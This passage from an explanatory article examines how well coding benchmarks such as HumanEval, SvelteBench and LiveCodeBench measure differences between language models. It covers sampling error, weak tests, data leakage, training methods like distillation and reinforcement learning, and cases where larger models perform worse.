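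SvelteBench has the same limitation and far fewer tasks. It tests whether models can write small components for web pages with Svelte, a programming framework. It follows HumanEval's method, according to Svelte Themes' *Svelte Bench*. In one task, the model must write a counter with buttons to raise and lower a number.

The blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 Hits 100% on SvelteBench* lists nine tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 passed all of them every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper model from the same company, had a pass@1 of 40% on a task called "inspect". If it passed the other eight every time, its average would be 93.3%, and the whole gap between the two models would come from a single task. According to the benchmark's notes, that task has correctness problems.

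A very cheap model can also score close to the maximum. In January 2026, Svelte (2026) ran GLM-4.7-flashx on a later version of the benchmark, with access to an online service that Svelte provides for AI models. The model passed 20 of 22 individual tests, and the run cost about three cents. The two failed tests were in different tasks, so it completed only seven of the nine tasks, which makes its score 91% by tests but 78% by tasks.

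A tie near 100% is good evidence that both models can do tasks like those in the test, if the tests are sound. It can't show which model would do better on harder tasks, because the test didn't include any. With only nine tasks, even the conclusion about similar tasks is uncertain, because a model that succeeds on 90% of such tasks has a 39% chance (0.9^9) of passing all nine.

### How large a gap can chance produce?

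The problems in a benchmark are a sample of all the similar problems that its makers could have chosen. With a different sample, a model would have a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a pass rate p on n problems, with one attempt at each, it is

√(p(1−p)/n)

A 90% pass rate on HumanEval's 164 problems has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/164), or about 2.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 85% to 95%.

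A difference between two scores is less certain than either score alone. If two models with pass rates near 90% each took a separate set of 164 problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.3 points. The gap would have to exceed about 6.5 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Detecting a two-point gap would take about 1,700 problems per model.

Models usually take the same problems, however, which allows a sharper comparison. Problems that both solve, or that both fail, don't help to decide which model is better, so only those on which the two disagree matter. Suppose model A solves 148 of HumanEval's problems and model B solves 141, a gap of 4.3 points. The results could look like either of these:

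| | Only A solves | Only B solves | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar failures | 8 problems | 1 problem | 1.8 points |
| Different failures | 20 problems | 13 problems | 3.5 points |

In the first case, A is probably the better model. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 would occur about 4% of the time. In the second case, chance could easily explain the gap. Both cases produce the same pair of overall scores, so a reader needs the results for each problem to know which case applies.

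Running more attempts on each problem reduces the variation from the model's random choice of tokens, but it doesn't make the problems more representative. A hundred attempts at each of SvelteBench's nine tasks would give a precise score for those nine, but that score could still be a poor guide to how the model performs on other tasks.

### Weak tests, leaked problems and scoring faults

Standard errors leave out mistakes in the benchmark itself. One common mistake is having too few tests to catch a wrong program. The example function earlier had to return the length of the longest run of one repeated character, and it had two tests. Here is an incorrect solution that passes both:

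```python
def longest_run(s: str) -> int:
    return max((s.count(c) for c in s), default=0)
```

This function counts how often the most common character occurs anywhere in the string. It correctly returns 3 for "aabbbc" and 0 for an empty string, but it returns 2 for "abab", where the longest run has length 1. HumanEval+ adds many more tests to the HumanEval problems to catch errors like this.

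Weak tests can also hide a real difference between models. Suppose one model writes correct programs for 90% of problems and another for 80%. If half of all wrong programs pass the tests, the models score 95% and 90%, and the gap shrinks from ten points to five.

*PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) measured this weakness by introducing small faults into correct Python programs and counting how many its tests caught. The tests covered far more ordinary cases than the two above, but they caught only 88.64% of the faults on average, missing about one in nine.

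Tests can also reject correct programs. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the tasks in that repository benchmark, chosen from those that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, and so at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every task correctly might therefore score well below 100%, and scores could level off while models were still improving.

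Scores can also rise because test problems leak into training data. HumanEval has been public since 2021, so later models may have trained on its problems and solutions. If a model can solve 75% of new problems but has memorized the answers to 30 of HumanEval's 164, it will score about 80%, almost five points higher than it would without the leak. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, had accidentally ended up in GPT-4's training data, and left that benchmark out of its results. LiveCodeBench helps avoid this problem by recording each problem's release date, so models can be tested on problems newer than their training data.

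The program that scores the answers can cause even larger errors. For InsiderLLM's *Qwen's Coding Model Looked Like the Worst*, Mark Bartlett tested several models on home computers in November 2026. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 3.3 billion active parameters, solved 61% of HumanEval, while Qwen3.6-27B, a general model, solved 84%. Bartlett found that two-thirds of the failures were correct code followed by an explanation in English. The scoring program had run the explanation as Python, which caused an error.

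Counting those answers as correct would raise the coding model's score to about 87%, slightly above the other model's, although a fair comparison would need the same check on both. On MBPP, the two models tied. The original 61% is a poor measure of how well the model writes code, but it matters to anyone whose editor inserts a model's output directly into a program, because the explanation would cause the same error there.

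A developer tested three sizes of a model made for Svelte and published the results on Ollama, a site for downloading models. On 204 questions, the version with 8 billion parameters scored 74.68% and the one with 14 billion scored 70.11%. The developer blames a scoring program that looked for particular keywords. Chance could also explain the gap, which is only about one standard error if the two results are treated as independent. On a separate test of 30 questions, the larger version scored 100% and the smaller one 82.8%, and the developer recommends relying on that test. But that difference is only about five questions, and choosing a test after seeing the results makes it easier to find the expected winner.

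### What harder problems reveal

Nogueira and colleagues tested six models on 1,651 programming-contest problems in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. The problems are self-contained, but no model solved more than 70% of them in any language with a standard prompt, even with five attempts. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones would probably do better. Many solutions were already public, but leaks raise scores, so they can't explain the low results.

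Nogueira and colleagues divided the problems into four levels by the complexity of human-written Python solutions. The table shows pass@1 for four of the models, averaged over the five languages.

| Difficulty | Problems | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini-2.0-flash | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 796 | 77% | 69% | 51% | 39% |
| Second | 520 | 51% | 31% | 14% | 9% |
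| Third | 261 | 31% | 14% | 5% | 2% |
| Hardest | 74 | 20% | 12% | 5% | 3% |

The gap between GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.0-flash is 8 points on the easiest problems, 20 on the second level and 8 on the hardest. The two Qwen models differ most on the easiest problems, by 12 points, and by only 2 on the hardest. An S-shaped curve would produce this pattern. A test separates two models best when they solve a moderate share of its problems, and problems that are too hard or too easy are equally uninformative.

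The two Qwen2.5-Coder models give the clearest evidence about size, because they belong to the same family. The 14-billion-parameter model passed 7 to 9 percentage points more of the individual tests in each of the five languages. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.0-flash did better still, and Nogueira and colleagues attribute this to their size. But OpenAI and Google have not published their parameter counts, and they were also trained differently from the Qwen models.

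The programming language also affects how large the differences between models look. GPT-4.1-mini passed 70% of the individual tests in Python and 67% in Rust. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B fell from 36% in Python to 25% in Rust, and nearly a third of its Rust results were compilation failures. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that small models have more trouble with Rust because the training data contain fewer examples of it. HumanEval and MBPP use only Python, the language in which all six models did best, so they may understate the differences between models in less common languages.

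Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, which had extra training on code, passed slightly more tests in Java, C and Rust than the general-purpose Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, twice as many. The larger model's programs failed to compile more often in all three languages. In Rust, 42% of them failed to compile, compared with 31% for the smaller model.

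## How training data and method can outweigh size

Better training can make up for far more than a twofold difference in size. *Assessing Small Language Models for Code Generation* (Hasan, Waseem and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 open models with 0.4 billion to 9 billion parameters. Each model wrote ten programs for every problem in HumanEval, MBPP and Mercury, another set of short Python tasks. The table gives the average pass@1 across the three benchmarks for the eight model families tested at more than one size.

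| Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| PolyCoder | 0.01 (0.4 billion) | 0.03 (2.7 billion) |
| InCoder | 0.06 (1.3 billion) | 0.10 (6.7 billion) |
| CodeGemma | 0.28 (2 billion) | 0.49 (7 billion) |
| StarCoder2 | 0.42 (3 billion) | 0.47 (7 billion) |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.43 (1.3 billion) | 0.56 (6.7 billion) |
| Yi-Coder | 0.49 (1.5 billion) | 0.59 (9 billion) |
| OpenCodeInterpreter | 0.53 (1.3 billion) | 0.67 (6.7 billion) |
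| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.54 (1.5 billion) | 0.65 (7 billion) |

The larger model did better within every family, but the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder beat the largest PolyCoder, InCoder, CodeGemma and StarCoder2 models. It also beat Meta's 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama, which scored 0.37.

Hasan and colleagues did not count how often the larger model won, but the count can be worked out from their averages. Excluding pairs of equal size, the larger model won all 10 comparisons within a family. Between families, it won 103 of 161, lost 56 and tied 2, so choosing the larger model would have picked the better one about 64% of the time. Even when the larger model had at least four times as many parameters, it lost 15 of 56 comparisons.

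These figures depend slightly on what counts as a family. OpenCodeInterpreter is DeepSeek-Coder with further training, and if the two count as one family, the larger model wins all 12 pairs within families and 101 of the 159 pairs across families. Each model also appears in many pairs, and two weak models from 2022 account for 16 of the 56 losses. All 20 models date from 2022 to 2024, so the count is little help in choosing a model now.

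In the two related families, further training raised the average score of the 1.3-billion-parameter model from 0.43 to 0.53. Making DeepSeek-Coder five times larger, without that training, raised the score from 0.43 to 0.56.

### What developers can change besides size

Developers can train a small model on more tokens per parameter, a trade-off that scaling laws describe. They can also choose better training text, have a stronger model write worked solutions for it to learn from, or reward it for writing programs that pass tests.

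Phi-1, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters, was an early demonstration of what better training text can do. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar et al., 2023) describes training it on only about 7 billion tokens, over several passes. About 6 billion were code and other web text that a classifier had picked for its teaching value. GPT-3.5 wrote the rest as textbook passages and exercises. Phi-1 solved 50.6% of the HumanEval problems, compared with 28.8% for the 12-billion-parameter Codex two years earlier.

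Having a stronger model, the teacher, write the solutions that a small model, the student, trains on is a form of distillation. Most code on the internet is finished code, which doesn't show how its author arrived at it. A teacher can write out a reasoning trace that includes the algorithm it considered first, the case where that algorithm failed, and the fix. Training on the trace lets the student practise each of these steps.

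Imitation has a limit, because the student sees only what its teacher can already do. Reinforcement learning removes the teacher. The model writes several programs for one problem, a computer runs them against tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A common method, called GRPO, compares each attempt with the others in its group. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, give the formula as

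advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts and 4 pass. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each pass gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so training pushes the model towards the four attempts that worked. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, no attempt is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method works best on problems the model sometimes solves, which is why developers usually fine-tune on worked solutions first.

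### The recipe for VibeThinker-3B

VibeThinker-3B, a dense model with 3 billion parameters, combines all these methods. Sina Weibo, the company behind the Chinese social network, released it in June 2026. It starts from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, one of the models that Hasan and colleagues tested, and has the same number of parameters. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, describe the following steps:

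1. **Problems.** They took maths problems with trustworthy answers and programming problems with trustworthy tests, and rewrote them to produce many new ones. Strong teacher models solved each new problem several times, and the most frequent answer became the reference.
2. **Solutions.** The teachers wrote several complete reasoning traces for each problem, so that the student would see more than one way to solve it. Xu and colleagues discarded traces with wrong answers or code that failed, and samples that shared runs of words with the benchmarks.
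3. **Fine-tuning.** The model went through the whole collection five times. It then went twice through a harder selection, with traces of at least 5,000 tokens and only problems that an earlier model, VibeThinker-1.5B, had failed in at least six of eight attempts.
4. **Merging.** Xu and colleagues saved copies of the model during fine-tuning and looked for the copy that found the most valid solutions in each subject when allowed several attempts. They then merged the parameters of these copies into one model.
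5. **Reinforcement learning.** The model practised maths, then programming, then science. In programming, the reward came from running each program against test cases.
6. **Self-distillation.** They collected correct solutions from the versions of the model that had finished each of the three subjects, and trained a single model on them. They preferred solutions that this model still found improbable, because it had more to learn from those.
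7. **Instructions.** A last round of reinforcement learning taught the model to follow requests about format, length and content.

In step 5, Xu and colleagues also gave more weight to problems at the edge of the model's ability. If a share p of attempts succeeds, the weight is

w = exp(−γD), where D = p ln(p/0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.5)

and γ is a positive constant. The weight is 1 when half the attempts succeed and falls as p moves towards 0 or 1. With γ set to 1 for illustration, a problem that the model solves in 4 of 16 attempts gets a weight of 0.88, and one that it solves in 15 of 16 gets 0.63.

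The method depends on stronger models, which wrote the solutions that the small model learned from. Sina Weibo avoided the cost of running a large model, but someone still had to train the stronger ones.

Nobody outside the company can tell which steps matter most. In *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, Raschka points out that Xu and colleagues did not test the effect of leaving out each step or publish the total computing cost. For the earlier 1.5-billion-parameter model, the company reported a training cost of $7,800, not including the cost of the base model. That model scored 51.1 on LiveCodeBench v6, up from 0.0 for its base. The zero probably reflects the base model's poor grasp of what the test requires as well as its weak programming.

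### What the small model gained and what it lacks

Xu and colleagues compared VibeThinker-3B with many larger models on two sets of contest problems, LiveCodeBench v6 and OJBench, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Total parameters | LiveCodeBench v6 | OJBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 80.2 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 62.0 | 23.5 | 76.2 |
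| Nemotron-3-Nano | 30 billion | 68.3 | – | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 235 billion | 74.1 | 32.5 | 81.1 |
| LongCat Flash | 560 billion | 79.4 | 40.7 | 81.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 80.8 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 85.5 | 55.0 | 86.0 |

On LiveCodeBench, VibeThinker-3B beat open models of 30 billion to 560 billion parameters and came within 0.6 points of DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion. OJBench is harder for every model here, and the largest models have larger leads on it. DeepSeek V3.2's lead grows to 9.8 points, and GLM-5's grows from 5.3 to 16.4. LiveCodeBench may be too easy to show the full gap between VibeThinker-3B and the best large models.

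Small differences in this table are not very reliable because, as Raschka notes, the rival scores come from developers' reports and public leaderboards rather than one shared test. For example, Xu and colleagues list DeepSeek R1-0528 at 68.7 on LiveCodeBench v6, while a report from Nvidia lists it at 73.3. That 4.6-point difference is larger than several of the gaps between VibeThinker-3B and the much larger models it appears to match.

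VibeThinker is clearly weakest on the science questions. Xu and colleagues explain this much as Roberts and colleagues explained their own results, by saying that reasoning compresses into few parameters and facts do not. But in the table, Qwen3.5-4B, which is only slightly larger, scored six points higher than VibeThinker on GPQA-Diamond and 18 points lower on LiveCodeBench, so some of VibeThinker's weakness in science must come from which skills its developers chose to train.

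The model also uses many tokens to reach an answer. Xu and colleagues do not give an average, but they trained it with a 64,000-token limit. The sample code in Hugging Face's *VibeThinker 3B*, a copy of the model's documentation, allows up to 102,400. In one user's test on Hugging Face, which had 80 logic puzzles and no programming, the model used about 7,000 tokens per puzzle, including retries to fix the output format.

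A 3-billion-parameter model needs about 4.2 × 10^13 operations to write 7,000 tokens, by the rule of two operations per active parameter per token. Qwen3-235B-A22B, with 22 billion active parameters, could write roughly 950 tokens with the same amount of computation. A short function takes far fewer tokens than that if the large model answers directly. But the large models in the table also reason at length, so the small one probably still needs much less computation on contest problems.

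### A student that overtook its teacher

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) makes it possible to separate the effects of imitation from those of reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned two of Alibaba's base models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, on solutions to programming problems by DeepSeek-R1-0528, which has 671 billion. They then applied reinforcement learning in a fixed order: human preferences, instruction following, maths, programming contests and repairs to existing software.

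| LiveCodeBench v6 | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter student | 56.7 | 71.1 |
| 14-billion-parameter student | 63.1 | 74.6 |
| Teacher (671 billion) | – | 73.3 |

After imitation alone, the 14-billion-parameter student scored about ten points below its teacher. Reinforcement learning added 11.5 points and put it slightly ahead. A student can therefore pass its teacher when tests provide a training signal independent of the teacher. The student also led by 10.5% to 7.0% on the medium-difficulty problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a harder benchmark.

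The teacher still scored higher than the student on other benchmarks: 81.0 against 69.6 on GPQA-Diamond; 85.0 against 77.0 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge; and 57.6 against 43.1 on SWE-bench Verified. Wang and colleagues had trained the student for exactly the kind of software repair that SWE-bench Verified tests. Of the two students, whose training was similar but not identical, the one with more parameters scored higher.

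### What size adds when both models train for contests

Nvidia researchers Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) later trained a small model and a very large one for programming contests in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. The small model, Nemotron-3-Nano, has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. The large one, Nemotron-3-Ultra, has 550 billion, of which 55 billion are active. Both learned from solutions by the same teacher model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They were tested on LiveCodeBench Pro and on the 2025 problems from two contests, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) for school pupils and the ICPC World Finals for university teams. All scores are for a single attempt.

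| Test | Small, before | Large, before | Small, after | Large, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2025 (share of points) | 21.7% | 45.5% | 48.5% | 50.7% |
| ICPC 2025 | 16.9% | 54.0% | 51.0% | 57.4% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 17.6% | 72.6% | 71.6% | 74.5% |

On LiveCodeBench Pro, contest training narrowed the gap between the small model and the large one from 55 points to 2.9. That nearly made up for the large model's advantage from having about eighteen times as many parameters and from whatever else went into it. The large model still scored higher on all three tests.

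These gaps probably understate the value of size, because the small model got much more training. It trained on 1.2 million worked solutions, going through them three times, and then had reinforcement learning. The large model trained on about 478,000 solutions, going through them once, and had no contest-specific reinforcement learning because that would have cost too much at that scale. Ficek and colleagues conclude that a little fine-tuning of a strong large model can beat extensive training of a small one when running costs don't matter.

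The shared teacher may also have limited both models' scores. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 55.3% on the IOI problems, and neither student reached that. When Ficek and colleagues retrained the large model on solutions by a stronger teacher, GLM-5.2, its score rose from 50.7% to 59.4%. The better teacher added 8.7 points, four times the difference between the small and large models trained by the weaker one. The researchers used the 2025 problems to guide their choice of teacher, so the 59.4% may be slightly too high.

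Training on the worked solutions raised the small model's score on the IOI problems from 21.7% to 46.7%, and reinforcement learning then added only 1.8 points. Reinforcement learning alone raised the untrained small model's score only to 24.9% after 30 steps. For Nemotron-Cascade, by contrast, reinforcement learning made a large difference. Ficek and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuned model was already so strong that it had little left to gain, and that a single pass-or-fail reward at the end of a very long answer gives a weak signal.

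The large model also gained more from feedback. Ficek and colleagues ran five rounds in which both models submitted ten programs per problem and then received the scores. The small model led by 361 points to 344, out of 600, after the first round, but the large model led by 502 to 468 after the fifth. Both passed the gold-medal mark of 438, the large model after three rounds and the small one after four.

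### When reasoning leaves no room for the answer

A model that reasons at length may also use up all its tokens before it writes any code. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) measured how often this happens in seven open models of 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, each limited to 32,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer together.

On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, overflow was rare for most models, although one with 7 billion parameters overflowed on 27.7% of the tasks. Overflow was common on programming contest problems, and some models overflowed on more than half of them. In 94% of all overflows, the model was repeating the same passage in a loop. Twist and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable next token, and they acknowledge that other settings might change how often models loop.

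Three of the models were Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Overflow fell sharply with size on every benchmark, and the largest almost never overflowed on short functions. So a small model that relies on long reasoning to match a large one may also be the most likely to overflow.

Twist and colleagues then switched the reasoning off. For short functions, models that answered directly often did as well as models that reasoned first, and they always produced an answer. On contest problems, however, reasoning raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score by 25 points on LiveCodeBench and 30 on CodeContests. Long reasoning thus explains much of how small models catch up on contest problems, but it is a poor explanation for the near-ties on HumanEval, where it often doesn't help.

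Averaged over all the benchmarks, Qwen3-8B used about 32,000 tokens per correct answer with reasoning and 8,100 without. A compromise is to stop the reasoning after a set number of tokens and make the model answer, which raised the average score of one 7-billion-parameter code model by almost 20 points. Asking for brevity in the prompt was less reliable. One such prompt cut overflow in Qwen3-8B from 21.4% to 3.6% with little change in accuracy, but made the 32-billion-parameter model 17 to 19 points less accurate, depending on the wording.

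### Why newer small models overtake older large ones

A model's abilities are largely fixed once training ends, but training data and methods keep improving. These improvements, which researchers call algorithmic progress, let developers reach the same performance with less computation or fewer parameters. In the comparisons from Hasan and colleagues' scores, the smaller model won in 56 cases, and in at least 33 of them it was also the newer model. Age doesn't explain every win, because in some the smaller model was older.

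Distillation speeds this up, because developers can train a small model on the outputs of the best earlier large model. DeepSeek-R1-0528 came out in May 2025, and by December Wang and colleagues had a model that beat it at programming contests with about 2% of its parameters. The small model's developers could start from solutions that had taken a lot of resources to produce the first time. The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well* describes another small model, Falcon H1R 7B from Abu Dhabi, whose developers say it matches models two to seven times its size.

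In *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), Xiao and colleagues estimated how quickly models are improving relative to their size. They define a model's density as the number of parameters that a reference family would need to match its benchmark scores, divided by the number it has. A 3-billion-parameter model that performs like a 30-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 10. They found that the highest density among open models doubled every three to four months. At that pace, a new model could match one released a year earlier while using an eighth to a sixteenth as many parameters.

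This "law" is a trend in benchmark scores, and its coding part is based on HumanEval and MBPP, so the faults of those tests affect it too. It is consistent with the scaling laws because density can double while models in every family still improve with size.

Developers of large models can make the same progress. GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 all came out before VibeThinker-3B and scored higher on both LiveCodeBench and OJBench. A new small model is most likely to beat a large one whose training is a generation behind, or whose developer didn't target the same tasks.

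### Are these models tuned to the benchmark?

Phi-1, a small model with a surprisingly high HumanEval score, shows signs of narrow training, but its other results don't fit memorized answers well. Hasan and colleagues measured 0.52 on HumanEval and only 0.22 on MBPP, whereas most of the other models did at least as well on MBPP. That gap could mean that phi-1's developers trained it for the test. But Gunasekar and colleagues had reported 55.5% on MBPP for the same model, which suggests that phi-1 was sensitive to how the tester worded the prompt. It also scored 0.49 on Mercury, ahead of CodeLlama, which has five times the parameters and scored 0.45. Sensitivity to wording is still a form of narrowness, since phi-1's training exercises resembled HumanEval's format.

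For VibeThinker-3B, Xu and colleagues removed training samples that shared sequences of words with the benchmarks. This catches copies but not paraphrases, which their method of rewriting existing problems could produce. They also ran the model on eight LeetCode contests from 25 April to 31 May 2026, a better check because the contests took place after training had ended, according to The Decoder. The model passed on 123 of 128 attempts, compared with 122 for GPT-5.2, 115 for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and 128 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

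The 128 attempts cover only 32 problems, with four attempts at each. Four of the five failures came in a single contest, where seven other models also passed exactly 12 of 16, so all eight models probably failed the same hard problem. A model able to solve 90% of such problems would have about a 16% chance of solving at least 31 out of 32. The contests are good evidence against memorized answers, but 32 problems are too few to rank the models near the top.

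Ficek and colleagues tested contest training more strictly by running a large model, a version of Nemotron-3-Ultra, during the 2026 IOI, before the problems were public and under the contestants' time and submission limits. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. Training on old contests can therefore carry over to new ones, at least when up to 760 Nvidia processors are available. Ficek and colleagues did not report a 2026 result for the small model.

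VibeThinker-3B's developers acknowledge that they trained it for a particular kind of task, if not for a particular test. Its documentation recommends it for contest problems and advises against using it as a coding agent or for calling other software tools, because its training included no examples of either.

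## When the larger model does worse

VibeThinker-3B does well at contest problems because its developers trained it for them. Training a large model for one kind of work can also hold it back on another. A larger model may also do worse because it has learned more thoroughly what programmers usually write, and may keep writing that when a task calls for something unusual.

Researchers call it inverse scaling when performance gets worse as the models in one family get larger. A bad habit that gets stronger with size would make larger models do worse even when the models differ in little else. If a larger model does worse because its training doesn't match the task, that only contradicts the rule that the model with more parameters always wins.

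### Swapping `len` and `print`

Python lets programmers reassign the names of its built-in functions. Normally `len` returns the length of something and `print` displays it, but one line can exchange the two:

```python
len, print = print, len

def show_length(items):
    """Display how many items there are."""
```

To do what its description asks, this function must now call `len(print(items))`. The usual `print(len(items))` would display the whole list and then crash.

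Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, built 1,000 examples like this one from functions in 559 GitHub projects. For each function, they picked two built-in functions that it used and added a line swapping their names. They then prepared two endings: the original code, which the swap had made wrong, and the same code with the two names exchanged, which was correct. They measured the probability each model assigned to the two endings, without having it write any code, and calculated a loss, which is high when the correct ending gets a small share of the probability.

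Every model ranked the wrong ending above the right one every time, so accuracy was zero at all sizes and only the loss could show a trend. The table gives the correlation between model size and loss, both on logarithmic scales. A value near 1 means larger models did steadily worse.

| Model family | Main training | Correlation of size with loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | General text | 0.97 |
| OPT | General text | 0.94 |
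| InstructGPT | General text, then instructions | 0.94 |
| CodeGen-multi | Code in several languages | 0.46 |
| CodeGen-mono | The same, then more Python | 0.10 |
| FLAN-T5 | General text, then instructions | 0.01 |
| Codex | Code | −1.00 (two models only) |

Three of the families trained mainly on general text do worse as they get larger. The trend for the code models is mostly flat, except for Codex, which improves, though this is based on only two data points. Programmers would normally choose a code model for this work, so the families with the worst trend are the least relevant.

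Loss can also rise without more programs failing. Suppose a small model gives the correct ending 10% of the probability and a large one gives it 1%. The loss doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, but both models would choose the wrong ending. The larger models had become more confident in a mistake the smaller ones already made.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also showed both versions of each program to chat models and asked which was correct. Anthropic's two Claude models at the time chose correctly in 10% to 18% of cases, and the larger one did better. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose correctly in less than 4% of cases.

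### Why a habit can grow with size

The usual explanation comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that offered money for tasks on which larger models do worse. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe a cause they call a "strong prior". When the prompt conflicts with what a model learned in training, larger models seem to rely more on their training. In one winning task, the prompt redefines π as 462 and then asks a question that depends on the new value. In another, the model must repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake. Small models usually copy the mistake, and larger ones correct it more often.

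This kind of failure is compatible with the scaling laws. In ordinary Python, `print(len(items))` is common and `len(print(items))` almost never occurs, so a model that assigns high probability to the common form will have a lower average loss on ordinary code. Larger models are better at this kind of prediction. Files that swap the two names are so rare that they add almost nothing to the average, so the loss can fall smoothly as models grow, even if the models get worse at those files.

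On several of the contest's winning tasks, performance fell as models got larger, then improved again in the largest models of Google's PaLM family. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that a trend among smaller models may not predict even the direction of change in larger ones. They ranked models by the computation used in training, so their results don't separate the effect of more parameters from the effect of more training text.

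### Bugs in the prompt

Chen and colleagues found that Codex models wrote worse code than they were capable of when the prompt contained code with subtle bugs. The shortfall grew with model size, and it remained when the prompt also told the model to write correct code.

Their explanation is that Codex learned to continue code in the way that best matches its training data. A file with mistakes near the top probably has more further down, so a good prediction of that file includes new mistakes. The model follows the buggy prompt too closely, whereas with swapped names it gives the prompt too little weight. The bug result is nearer to what McKenzie and colleagues call unwanted imitation, where a model reproduces bad patterns from its training data.

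Chen and colleagues expected that bugs in the prompt would still make models' code worse as models grew, and perhaps by a larger margin. A larger model can lose more to these bugs and still outperform a smaller one. Suppose bugs cut a small model's pass rate from 15% to 12% and a large model's from 35% to 25%. The large model loses 10 points rather than 3, but it still solves about twice as many problems. The real results followed the same general pattern. McKenzie and colleagues note that Codex's performance on buggy prompts still improved with size. This is therefore not inverse scaling in the strict sense.

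### Do recent models still fail in this way?

Recent models still have trouble when familiar symbols change meaning. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 leading models on programs in a small C-like language. The prompt included the language's formal rules, and the models had to work out the final value of each variable. Under the normal rules, accuracy reached 90%. The researchers then swapped the meanings of common operators, so that `2 + 2` equalled 0, and also tried longer and more complex programs. These changes lowered accuracy by as much as 40 to 60 points.

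Habit may not be the only cause. In another version, Thimmaiah and colleagues replaced the operators with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which is rare in training data. Models have no habitual use of these symbols to override, so errors on this version suggest that they also have trouble applying unfamiliar rules. Under the normal rules, they can rely on what they have already learned about C.

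Reasoning before answering doesn't remove the problem. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) gave open coding and reasoning models the easier task of predicting whether a program will run and, if not, which rule it breaks. If the rules swap multiplication and division, for example, `i / 0` is harmless and `i * 0` is an error. The researchers tested models with and without written reasoning, and in general the models still relied on what they had learned in training. They did especially badly with swapped or unfamiliar symbols. Accuracy also fell as programs became longer. The median length was 19 lines in the human-written set and 786 in the randomly generated set.

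Neither result shows that the habit still grows with size. The drop of 40 to 60 points is the difference between normal and altered conditions, and a large model could drop that much and still beat a small one. Both experiments also tested whether models can follow a program's execution in text. A coding tool that runs its own programs would get an error from `print(len(items))` and could try again.

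### A 3-billion-parameter model that beat a 7-billion one

A more practical reversal appeared in code editors' autocomplete, where the model is given the code before and after the cursor and must write what belongs between them. *SynConfRoute* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) compared 29 code models on this task, called fill-in-the-middle, while developing a way to pass hard requests from a small model to a large one. Its main test has 1,033 tasks, each made by removing one line from a HumanEval solution.

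Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved 64.7% of the tasks and the 32-billion-parameter model in the same family solved 64.8%, a difference of about one task. The 7-billion-parameter model solved only 54.0%. Qwen3-Coder-Next, a newer 80-billion-parameter model that Alibaba's Qwen team trained for agent work, solved 41.1%. The largest model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, scored highest, at 72.3%.

The 7-billion-parameter model's poor result is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap of 10.7 points is about five standard errors if the tasks are independent. The tasks aren't fully independent, since they come from only 164 functions, but that would hardly explain so large a gap.

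Thangarajah and colleagues rule out quantization (storing parameters with fewer bits to save memory) as the cause. They ran the small and mid-sized models at about four bits per parameter. At 16 bits, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 64.4%, almost the same as at four. They also report 54.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, but their description of the quantization experiment mentions only the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, so the check is less convincing for the 7-billion-parameter model than for the 3-billion-parameter one.

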